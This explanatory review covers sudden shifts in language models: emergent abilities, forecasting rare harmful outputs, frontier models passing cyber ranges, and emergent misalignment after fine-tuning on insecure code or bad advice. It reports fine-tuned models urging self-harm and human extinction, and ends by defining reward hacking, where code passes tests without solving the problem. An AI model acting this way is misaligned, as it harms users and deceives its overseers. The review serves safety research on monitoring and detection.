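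Curvature is most informative about a behaviour when the loss is measured on examples of that behaviour. Kalra and colleagues calculated how large a fine-tuning step on one kind of data could be before it raised the loss on another. When they fine-tuned OLMo-2 7B on mathematics with steps larger than the limit for general text, its scores tended to improve on school mathematics but worsen on a broad test of knowledge. The data mix predicted by the calculation had about 70 per cent pretraining data, and the best compromise in actual training had about 60 per cent. A developer could apply the same calculation to examples of refusing dangerous requests, to check whether a planned fine-tuning run is likely to weaken those refusals, but Kalra and colleagues tested it only on general text, mathematics and knowledge.

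## Capabilities that appear suddenly

Optimiser statistics describe how training is going but show little about which tasks a model can do, so developers find that out by testing. The best-known dispute over abrupt shifts began with tests of increasingly large models.

### The claim and the reply

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues gathered test results from several families of language models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, and plotted accuracy against model scale. On tasks such as arithmetic and translation, accuracy followed a step or an S-shaped curve. They called an ability emergent if extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted it.

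Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the step. Suppose a ten-token answer earns a point only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Loss on the whole answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
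| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Accuracy per token rises by about a quarter from the first row to the last, while the score rises more than eightfold. At lower accuracies, a small test may show no progress. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token earns the point about once in 1,000 attempts, and one with 0.60 about once in 165, so both would usually score zero on a test of 50 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored published results with continuous measures, most of the steps turned into smooth curves.

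A sudden jump that comes from the scoring method can still matter in practice. As Snell, Wallace and colleagues point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), the result that users or policymakers care about may be all-or-nothing. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Some steps remain after rescoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that 8 per cent of the datasets with sharp breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, stayed emergent. Snell and colleagues scored models by the probability the models gave to the correct answer and still saw a threshold on two standard tests, CommonsenseQA and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects).

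Sharp changes also occur within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had ten runs of each size, each with a different random seed, which determines random choices such as the initial parameters. In one task, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. The probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Because probability is continuous, the jump was not created by a pass-or-fail threshold. However, the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether it took ten steps or 1,000.

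The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns. The researchers copied the patterns of 16 attention heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, and this recovered most of the improvement. They had picked those heads for their effect on the same prompt, which made a good result more likely, but a second experiment also links such jumps to attention. On an artificial task with a known correct attention pattern, a model normally learned in plateaus and jumps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct pattern from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

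*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* provides weaker evidence. It describes a model with 3.6 million parameters, trained to write text in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time, whose output was sampled regularly in five runs. Several measures changed together about 40 per cent of the way through training, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. The average length of the model's correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different non-words peaked and then fell sharply.

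The researchers argue that their measures are continuous and so avoid Schaeffer's objection. But a word counts as correct only if every character is right, which is the ten-token problem on a smaller scale. Their main statistic is the variance divided by the mean of the number of correct words in a 21-word window. It fell from about 1 to below 1, which they interpret as a sign of new order. If each word is independently correct with probability q, however, this ratio is 1 − q, so it falls as correct words become more common, whether gradually or suddenly.

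Kangaslahti and colleagues' method, POLCA, uses the loss to group examples, so it needs no pass mark. On English text, the part of the loss linked to one direction in parameter space sometimes changed suddenly while the total loss on the same examples fell smoothly. Along another direction, the loss on phrases that rename the preceding noun moved in the opposite direction to the loss on similar-looking items in lists.

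POLCA's figure of 36 per cent for groups with hidden breakthroughs counts late changes, whether or not they are steep, so it is not itself evidence of sharp change. The method dates a breakthrough to the moment of greatest acceleration, which even a gentle curve has. A sudden change along one direction may also have no effect on behaviour if movement in other directions cancels it. The method also needs closely spaced checkpoints, every 20 steps in the arithmetic experiment, which would take a lot of computing resources for a large model.

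### The part played by chance

Studies of scale usually train one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, depending on whether they could handle the longer numbers. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

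Suppose that 40 per cent of runs succeed at one model size and 60 per cent at the next size up. With a single run of each, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.6) that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, which would look like a sudden new ability. There is also a 16 per cent chance of the reverse.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them. Successful runs appeared abruptly as the models grew, starting at three layers or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

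Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers ran a more realistic test with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer in 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version, then trained the copies further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. With 5 per cent MMLU questions in the mix, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups. With more than 20 per cent, all of them scored at about the level of guessing (25 per cent) or better. Much of the apparent ability was therefore learning to answer with a letter. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored at about the level of guessing or better with 10 per cent MMLU questions.

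The seed also affects when an ability appears. In the counting task of Baherwani and colleagues, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue the sequence, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different steps, so a developer who knew the average still would not know when the ability would appear in a particular run.

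These results partly support both sides of the dispute. A given model may either have a skill or lack it, while the probability that training produces the skill changes smoothly with model size.

### Bringing an ability forward

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues create a trend by fine-tuning. A model that fails a task when it sees only a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on that task, and with more fine-tuning data, even weaker models succeed. They use the pretraining loss L as the measure of a model's strength and describe accuracy by

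accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

Accuracy stays at a floor, B, until the loss falls to E, the point of emergence, and then rises in a straight line with slope A. The point of emergence depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C.

Snell and colleagues fit A, B, k, α and C to the results of fine-tuned weak models. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

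They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, and compared its predictions with larger models from the same family. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true value. They then withheld the later checkpoints to find out how early the method works. On MMLU, they could predict emergence from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K (school mathematics), 2.3 for CoLA (judging grammar) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

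A fourfold lead in compute is too short if the developer's next model will use ten times as much. Snell and colleagues contrast it with the 1,000-fold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, on abilities that smaller models already had in part. Their margin of error is also wide. They estimate that lowering the loss of Llama 2, Meta's open model, by 0.15 nats would require increasing its size from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1 nats could mean a more than twofold error in model size.

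The Llama estimate is for solving the difficult programming problems in a test called APPS, the only ability they forecast before any model in the family had shown it. They predicted that it would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would take a larger model trained on the same data.

The method has succeeded on one family of models, in retrospective tests of abilities that researchers already knew would appear. Snell and colleagues warn that it may not transfer to models trained in other ways, or to agents that must combine many skills. The results on random seeds raise another problem, because researchers cannot tell from one run per model size how much the point of emergence varies by chance. The method also needs fine-tuning examples, so a developer can use it only for an ability that someone has already thought of.

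### Rare behaviour at large scale

A behaviour can also appear suddenly when the model hasn't changed, because a deployed model receives far more queries than its developer tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such behaviours from a small sample of queries. For each test query, they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to that query shows the behaviour. A query may have a probability of 0.001 even if the model refused it every time during ordinary testing. The highest of these probabilities tend to grow predictably with the number of queries.

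Jones and colleagues rely on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If p is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, −log p often falls as a power of n. For example, one query in 100 might have an elicitation probability of at least e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005), and one in 1,000 at least e⁻⁵ (about 0.007). The exponent halves with this tenfold increase in queries, so if the pattern continues, the forecast is e^−2.5 (0.08) for one query in 10,000 and e^−1.25 (0.29) for one in 100,000. A model that looked safe on 1,000 queries could then be expected to fail more than a quarter of the time on one query in 100,000. In practice, the researchers convert each probability to −log(−log p), which turns the curve into a straight line, and fit the line to the ten highest values.

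The researchers tested this forecasting method on attempts to make Claude models give instructions for producing 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quicker to calculate than that of any useful instructions. They always drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same source.

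The method has done less well on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

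They describe two ways the forecast can fail. The true curve may bend away from the line in either direction beyond the tested range. Deployment may also include a rare kind of query missing from the test set, which is likely to make the forecast too low. Drawing the line differently cannot fix the second problem, because the highest test scores may carry no information about the missing queries.

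Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model until its riskiest scores follow the line. In an artificial game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. A developer who did this would have to repeat any other tests, since fine-tuning changes the model.

The sampling technique in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) could give the forecast more precise elicitation probabilities. OpenAI simulates deployment with realistic prompts, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such a simulation loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

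### Jumps between releases in 2026

People outside a company usually see only a few finished models, often with one score each. Frontier models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

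A score that rises from 1 per cent in March to 70 per cent in November may have risen gradually or jumped, and those two results alone are not enough to tell which. If the odds of success almost doubled every month, the score would have been 13 per cent in July and 38 per cent in September. But it could also have stayed at 1 per cent until October and then jumped to 70 per cent.

Scores from the months in between help only if the testers used the same setup, because the setup alone can change a score by about 30 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on one setup and 100 per cent on another that was adapted for OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported 99.9 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, but comparing that score with the newer model's 70.3 per cent doesn't establish that performance declined.

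A pass-or-fail test gives even less detail. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest cyber range. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network has no intentionally planted route for an attacker. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

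Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the test was easier than a real attack because the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

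The runs show a large rise in the pass rate. If GPT-6 Astra's true rate were below 76 per cent, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 11 times in a row. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, the same reasoning puts its rate below about 22 per cent.

A capability can appear suddenly even if the underlying skill has grown steadily. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and every step must work. If each step works 85 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds about 0.6 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds 19 per cent of the time, and at 99.8 per cent, 94 per cent of the time. Steady progress on the steps could therefore take a model from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding within a release or two.

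Intermediate pass rates do occur on an easier range, the institute's 32-step network The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* covers this range. An early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6. If the steps were independent, this would correspond to success rates of about 96.3 and 98.4 per cent per step. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the later checkpoint was better, because two models that each succeed 45 per cent of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

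Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the two OpenAI models before and after the Zero Energy jump, on short tasks that each test one skill. Average success rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It rose from 51 to 52 per cent in evading detection, which matters little on a range without defenders.

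These modest gains are consistent with steady progress that compounds over a long attack. They don't rule out a jump, because a test can't show improvement beyond a score of 100 per cent. GPT-6 Astra also solved one of Irregular's longer scenarios that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

A finer test would record how far each attempt gets, and how often a model completes each stage when testers start it there. It would include ranges of graded difficulty, so every model passes some and fails others. It would also report the time and cost of each success, which can keep improving after the pass rate reaches 100 per cent.

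Testers would need far more attempts as well. Even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a pass rate of 3 per cent. Thesis9 gives an estimated compute cost of $50 for GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, so 100 such runs would cost $5,000, and slower ones would cost more.

Developers could also run the same test on checkpoints from each model's training, which would give a change-point detector a series to analyse. The pattern of results would affect how much warning developers get before a model reaches a capability threshold in their safety policies. If success on each stage rises steadily, stage scores could show that a model is close to completing a range while the pass rate is still zero. But if models gain a missing skill all at once, even a detailed test may give no warning before the first model that has it.

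## When narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned

A model's character can also change quickly while its skills stay much the same. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws but doesn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but also became hostile on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

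Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes models broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time after training on harmful medical, legal or security advice, and less than half a per cent of the time after training on good advice in the same fields.

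### How researchers score it

Researchers usually test for broad misalignment by asking the model open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fits human values, and again on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on values and above 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold excludes the gibberish that a model may produce when fine-tuning has damaged it.

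The misalignment rate is the share of answers that meet both conditions, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Some leave refusals and incoherent answers out of the total. If 6 of 72 answers are misaligned and 12 are refusals or incoherent, the rate is 10 per cent when those 12 are left out and 8.3 per cent when they are counted. The choice of questions affects the rate more. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

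A single rate also doesn't show what kind of harm the model does. Domingues and colleagues built a test of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). They compared each model with itself before fine-tuning and left out items from the field it was trained on, because a model trained on bad medical advice is only doing its task when it gives more bad medical advice. Across eight models and 13 training datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviours had changed.

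### Building a persona direction

Testing every checkpoint this way takes a lot of compute, because the model must write out its answers and the judge must read them. Researchers can use less compute by measuring the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. At each layer, a token's activations form a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A persona direction is a direction in this space that is associated with a character trait.

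In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published a way to find such directions. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps:

1. Write an instruction that brings out the trait, such as being evil, and another that suppresses it. Have the model answer the same questions under each.
2. Have a judge score the answers, and keep only the coherent ones that follow their instruction.
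3. Average the activations at a chosen layer over the remaining answers, separately for each instruction.
4. Subtract the average for the harmless answers from the average for the evil ones.

Researchers check the direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. If the direction is right, the answers become more evil.

To measure a checkpoint, the software runs a fixed set of prompts through it, averages the activations and projects the average onto the direction. Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the direction, scaled to length 1, were (0.6, 0.8). An average activation of (10, 5) before fine-tuning projects to 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. If a later checkpoint's average is (11, 7), it projects to 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × 7 = 12.2, so the model has moved 2.2 units towards the trait.

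According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), Chen and colleagues used projections to predict how fine-tuning would shift a model's traits and to flag training data likely to cause unwanted shifts. Flagging the data is useful because a developer can do it before training starts.

The directions also exist before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working directions from OLMo-3 7B after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Those early directions still steered the finished model, although the directions kept rotating as training continued. A developer who has specified the trait can therefore build the measurement in advance, which was impossible with the progress measures for grokking.

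### The toxic-persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find their directions, without starting from a named trait. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, which here contained 2.1 million. The team ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen. Then they steered the model with each feature to see which ones affected its behaviour.

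Ten features had a strong effect. In ordinary text, the strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its rise during fine-tuning also distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

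This suggests why narrow fine-tuning has broad effects. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Making an unpleasant character more active raises the probability of bad code or bad advice, which lowers the loss on fine-tuning data that contains them. It also makes the character's other habits more likely.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, well above any rate they reached by fine-tuning. But only a fifth of the features they selected as likely causes had this effect, and the size of a feature's rise did not predict how well it steered the model. A monitor that looks for the largest rise may therefore track a side effect rather than a cause.

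Controlling the known features may not be enough either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that restrains them during fine-tuning. It worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment came back when training continued.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models fill in a questionnaire on moral values while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, the models' score for answering a repeated question consistently fell by 75 per cent on average. Training on secure code also lowered the score by 60 per cent, so inconsistency would be a poor warning sign of misalignment.

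### A lead across data mixtures

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the toxic-persona feature could reveal a problem that ordinary tests miss. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that was bad. The feature became clearly more active when 5 per cent of the examples (300) were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when 25 per cent of the examples (1,500) were bad for health advice, and 75 per cent (4,500) for code.

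The researchers suggest using such features as an early-warning system. However, they measured the feature's lead by comparing finished models, each trained on a different data mixture. Nobody followed the feature and the behaviour through a single run to see which moved first, so the lead time during training is unknown. In a run on very bad data, the two could rise together.

The rise at 5 per cent may mean that the model has a real tendency to misbehave that is too rare to show up in 44 prompts, or the model may be harmless and the rise a false alarm. Either way, a developer could treat the feature as a sign that a dataset needs checking, which is useful when a few hundred bad examples have slipped into a large collection.

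The method can help find problems nobody expected. When the researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without any test for misalignment, the toxic-persona feature was still among the top 100, so a person reading descriptions of those features might have noticed it. But the researchers still needed a test of the harmful behaviour to show that the feature caused it.

### Monitoring seven traits during training

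*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed test within training runs. They built seven directions for each model, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that express it and five that oppose it, and paired each instruction with 30 questions. This gave 150 activations on each side, and the direction is the difference between the two averages. They read the activations at the last token of the input, so the model didn't need to write any answers.

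At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and recorded how far the average had moved along each direction since the start. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, used these seven numbers to predict the misalignment rate. The monitor raised an alarm if the prediction was above 6 per cent.

The researchers first trained a separate forest to recognise dangerous drift in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B). They fine-tuned these models on four datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and harmless school mathematics, and scored each checkpoint's behaviour in the usual way. All of these runs used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

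They then tested the monitor on three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with sinister associations. With four models and three random seeds, this gave 36 runs. Each had 13 checkpoints, ten training steps apart, for a total of 468. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning that their measured misalignment rate was above 6 per cent, and 251 were safe. The monitor missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 per cent of the safe ones. The same test included several simpler signals:

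| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed (of 217) | False alarms (of 251) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 4 | 5 |
| "Evil" direction, built by Chen and colleagues' method | 8 | 64 |
| Drift along its most common direction | 41 | 12 |
| Total size of the change in activations | 52 | 5 |
| Training loss | 102 | 40 |

The evil direction caught nearly as many dangerous checkpoints, but it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Training loss was almost useless. The choice of traits also mattered. When the monitor used seven directions unrelated to safety, such as formality and humour, it missed about 80 of the dangerous checkpoints (37 per cent).

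The model became dangerous in 24 of the 36 runs. The alarm came before the measured rate crossed 6 per cent in four of those runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It was therefore on time or early in 20 of the 24, but the median lead time was zero. So Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor as a way to decide when to run a full behavioural test that uses few resources itself, and do not present it as a forecast.

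All nine of the monitor's errors were in timing. The five false alarms came in the four runs where it fired early. The four misses came from firing one checkpoint late in each of four other runs. The monitor fired in every dangerous run and in none of the 12 runs that stayed safe.

Those 12 runs were an easy test because they were all on the number sequences, which barely moved the models' activations. Nearly half of all the checkpoints were dangerous, a far higher share than a developer would normally expect.

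### Where the monitor fails

A harder test used advice on extreme sports. The researchers trained each model on reckless answers and, separately, on sensible answers to the same questions. The models trained on sensible answers hardly ever gave misaligned answers, but their activations still drifted 72 per cent as far as in the reckless runs for Llama and 65 per cent as far for Qwen. An alarm based on the size of the drift could easily confuse the two kinds of training. The seven-trait monitor mostly told them apart, because the pattern across the traits differed. It missed 6 of about 97 dangerous checkpoints and raised about 2 false alarms on some 215 safe ones.

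Longer harmless runs caused more false alarms. When the researchers trained a model on 5,000 ordinary instructions for 626 steps, an alarm based only on the main direction of drift fired falsely at about 69 per cent of the checkpoints. They fixed this by taking the step number into account and adding a long harmless run to the calibration data.

The monitor's performance also depends on the training method. Under full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters, the drift reached its full size by step 10, the earliest checkpoint after the start, so its size did not indicate how far the model had moved towards misalignment. A monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints. It still ranked checkpoints well, so a new threshold might recover much of the lost performance.

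The monitor's results on larger models varied. Without changes, it caught all 49 dangerous checkpoints of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, and raised 5 false alarms on 68 safe ones. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, and it still missed nine after the researchers recalibrated it on that model's own runs. Because the monitor measures change from the starting point, it never raised an alarm on models that were already misaligned at the start.

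Recalibrating the monitor requires examples of dangerous checkpoints. In one check, the researchers removed nearly all the datasets that cause misalignment from the calibration data. This left three dangerous checkpoints for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint when tested on these models. Mistral still had 65, and its monitor missed only 2 per cent. A developer who wants this kind of monitor must therefore deliberately make misaligned copies of the model, in several ways. Merely rewording the instructions used to build the directions also raised misses from 4 to 19, until the researchers adjusted the threshold.

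### How sharp the onset is

Some evidence suggests a sudden change. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in small models and reported a sharp transition, with a spike in the gradient norm and a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA parameters. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues looked for the same signs while training Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They found a turn near step 200 in the first phase, but it did not match the change in behaviour, and it did not recur when they made the model misaligned again.

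Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually grows with the logarithm of the fall in training loss. This relationship looks gradual, but their main example relates final loss to the alignment score, so it does not show how fast the change happens within a run.

As in the dispute over emergent abilities, counting answers below a cut-off can make a gradual change look steep. Suppose a model's scores for alignment with human values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the average falls steadily from 50 to 40, 30 and 20, the share of answers below the cut-off of 30 rises from 2 per cent to 16, 50 and 84. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided this problem by comparing average scores. In one training run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the average stayed close to normal until step 8 and then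 worsened sharply.

Their checkpoints were four or five steps apart, and each step used 128 examples, so the model saw at least 500 examples between measurements. The change could have taken all of that interval or only a small part of it. Nghiem and colleagues' checkpoints were ten steps apart, so when the alarm and the behaviour crossed their thresholds at the same checkpoint, either could have come first by several steps.

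Sampling noise makes the timing even less certain. Nghiem and colleagues scored each checkpoint on 72 answers. If all of them are usable, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers (5.6 per cent) is labelled safe and one with five (6.9 per cent) is labelled dangerous. A model with a true rate of 10 per cent would give four or fewer misaligned answers, and so be labelled safe, about one time in seven. An alarm that seems one checkpoint early or late may therefore be more accurate than the label.

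The random seed also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein trained Qwen3-235B on insecure code in two runs of about 40 steps each. The last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. To show that the onset is abrupt, researchers would need to save a checkpoint at nearly every step around it, collect several hundred answers from each checkpoint and repeat the run with many seeds. Existing experiments show that a model can become misaligned within a small part of a short run, but not whether it goes through a sharp transition.

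### Stopping before the change

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can often avoid the problem by ending training sooner. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds, and trained matching "twins" on secure code. They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its twin on 240 unfinished sentences, each completed three times. By this measure, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which are among the largest of the 12, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one seed.

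This low figure is for fine-tuning on insecure code, which is a weak cause of misalignment in small models. When the same researchers fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned.

When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, misalignment tended to appear after they had learned most of the task. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36. By then the models had gained an average of 93 per cent of their final skill at the task (range 75 to 100 per cent). In five of the seven runs, stopping at that checkpoint kept at least 90 per cent of that skill.

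With medical advice, however, misalignment appeared when the models had learned about 39 per cent of the task on average, and no early stopping point both avoided it and kept 90 per cent of the skill. This may be partly because the test's questions about harm and safety overlap with the subject of the training. Domingues and colleagues would exclude such questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein chose the safe checkpoints after the runs had finished. A developer could get a similar result during a run by testing each checkpoint as it is saved, stopping at the first failure and going back to the one before. The developer would need to detect the shift but not predict it, and would lose only a few steps of training. The seven-trait monitor could be used to choose which checkpoints need the full test.

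The comparison with a twin is harder to reproduce because it requires a clean version of the training data, and a developer who had one would train on that instead. The developer could compare the checkpoint with the original model, but ordinary fine-tuning also weakens alignment somewhat, so they would have to decide how much decline to accept. A checkpoint can also pass because the test is too small to detect a real difference.

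A model that passes one test may still fail another. The researchers also gave their models TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs on insecure code, while seven runs failed the main test and only five failed both. In two runs, truthfulness fell before the model had learned even 6 per cent of the task, too early for stopping training to help.

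Some misalignment may be hidden at the chosen checkpoint. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved no worse than its twin. Developers should therefore include such prompts in the test before relying on a checkpoint that looks safe.

Customers who fine-tune a closed model through a company's service may have no earlier checkpoints to go back to. Schreiber and Goldstein instead fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3 per cent of the default learning rate, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 per cent of the skill.

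Another option is to repair the model afterwards. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw an equally fast recovery with 40 examples of good financial advice, and the model then seemed to resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the repaired model misaligned again. A repaired model therefore needs the same monitoring in any later fine-tuning.

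## Sudden changes during reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on bad advice uses a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers. Any change in its behaviour therefore also changes what it learns from next. When the model happens to find a strategy that earns a high reward, training makes it use that strategy more often, which gives training more chances to strengthen it. The research group Geodesic calls these "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

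The strategy may not be one the developer wants. In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

### How a rare exploit takes over

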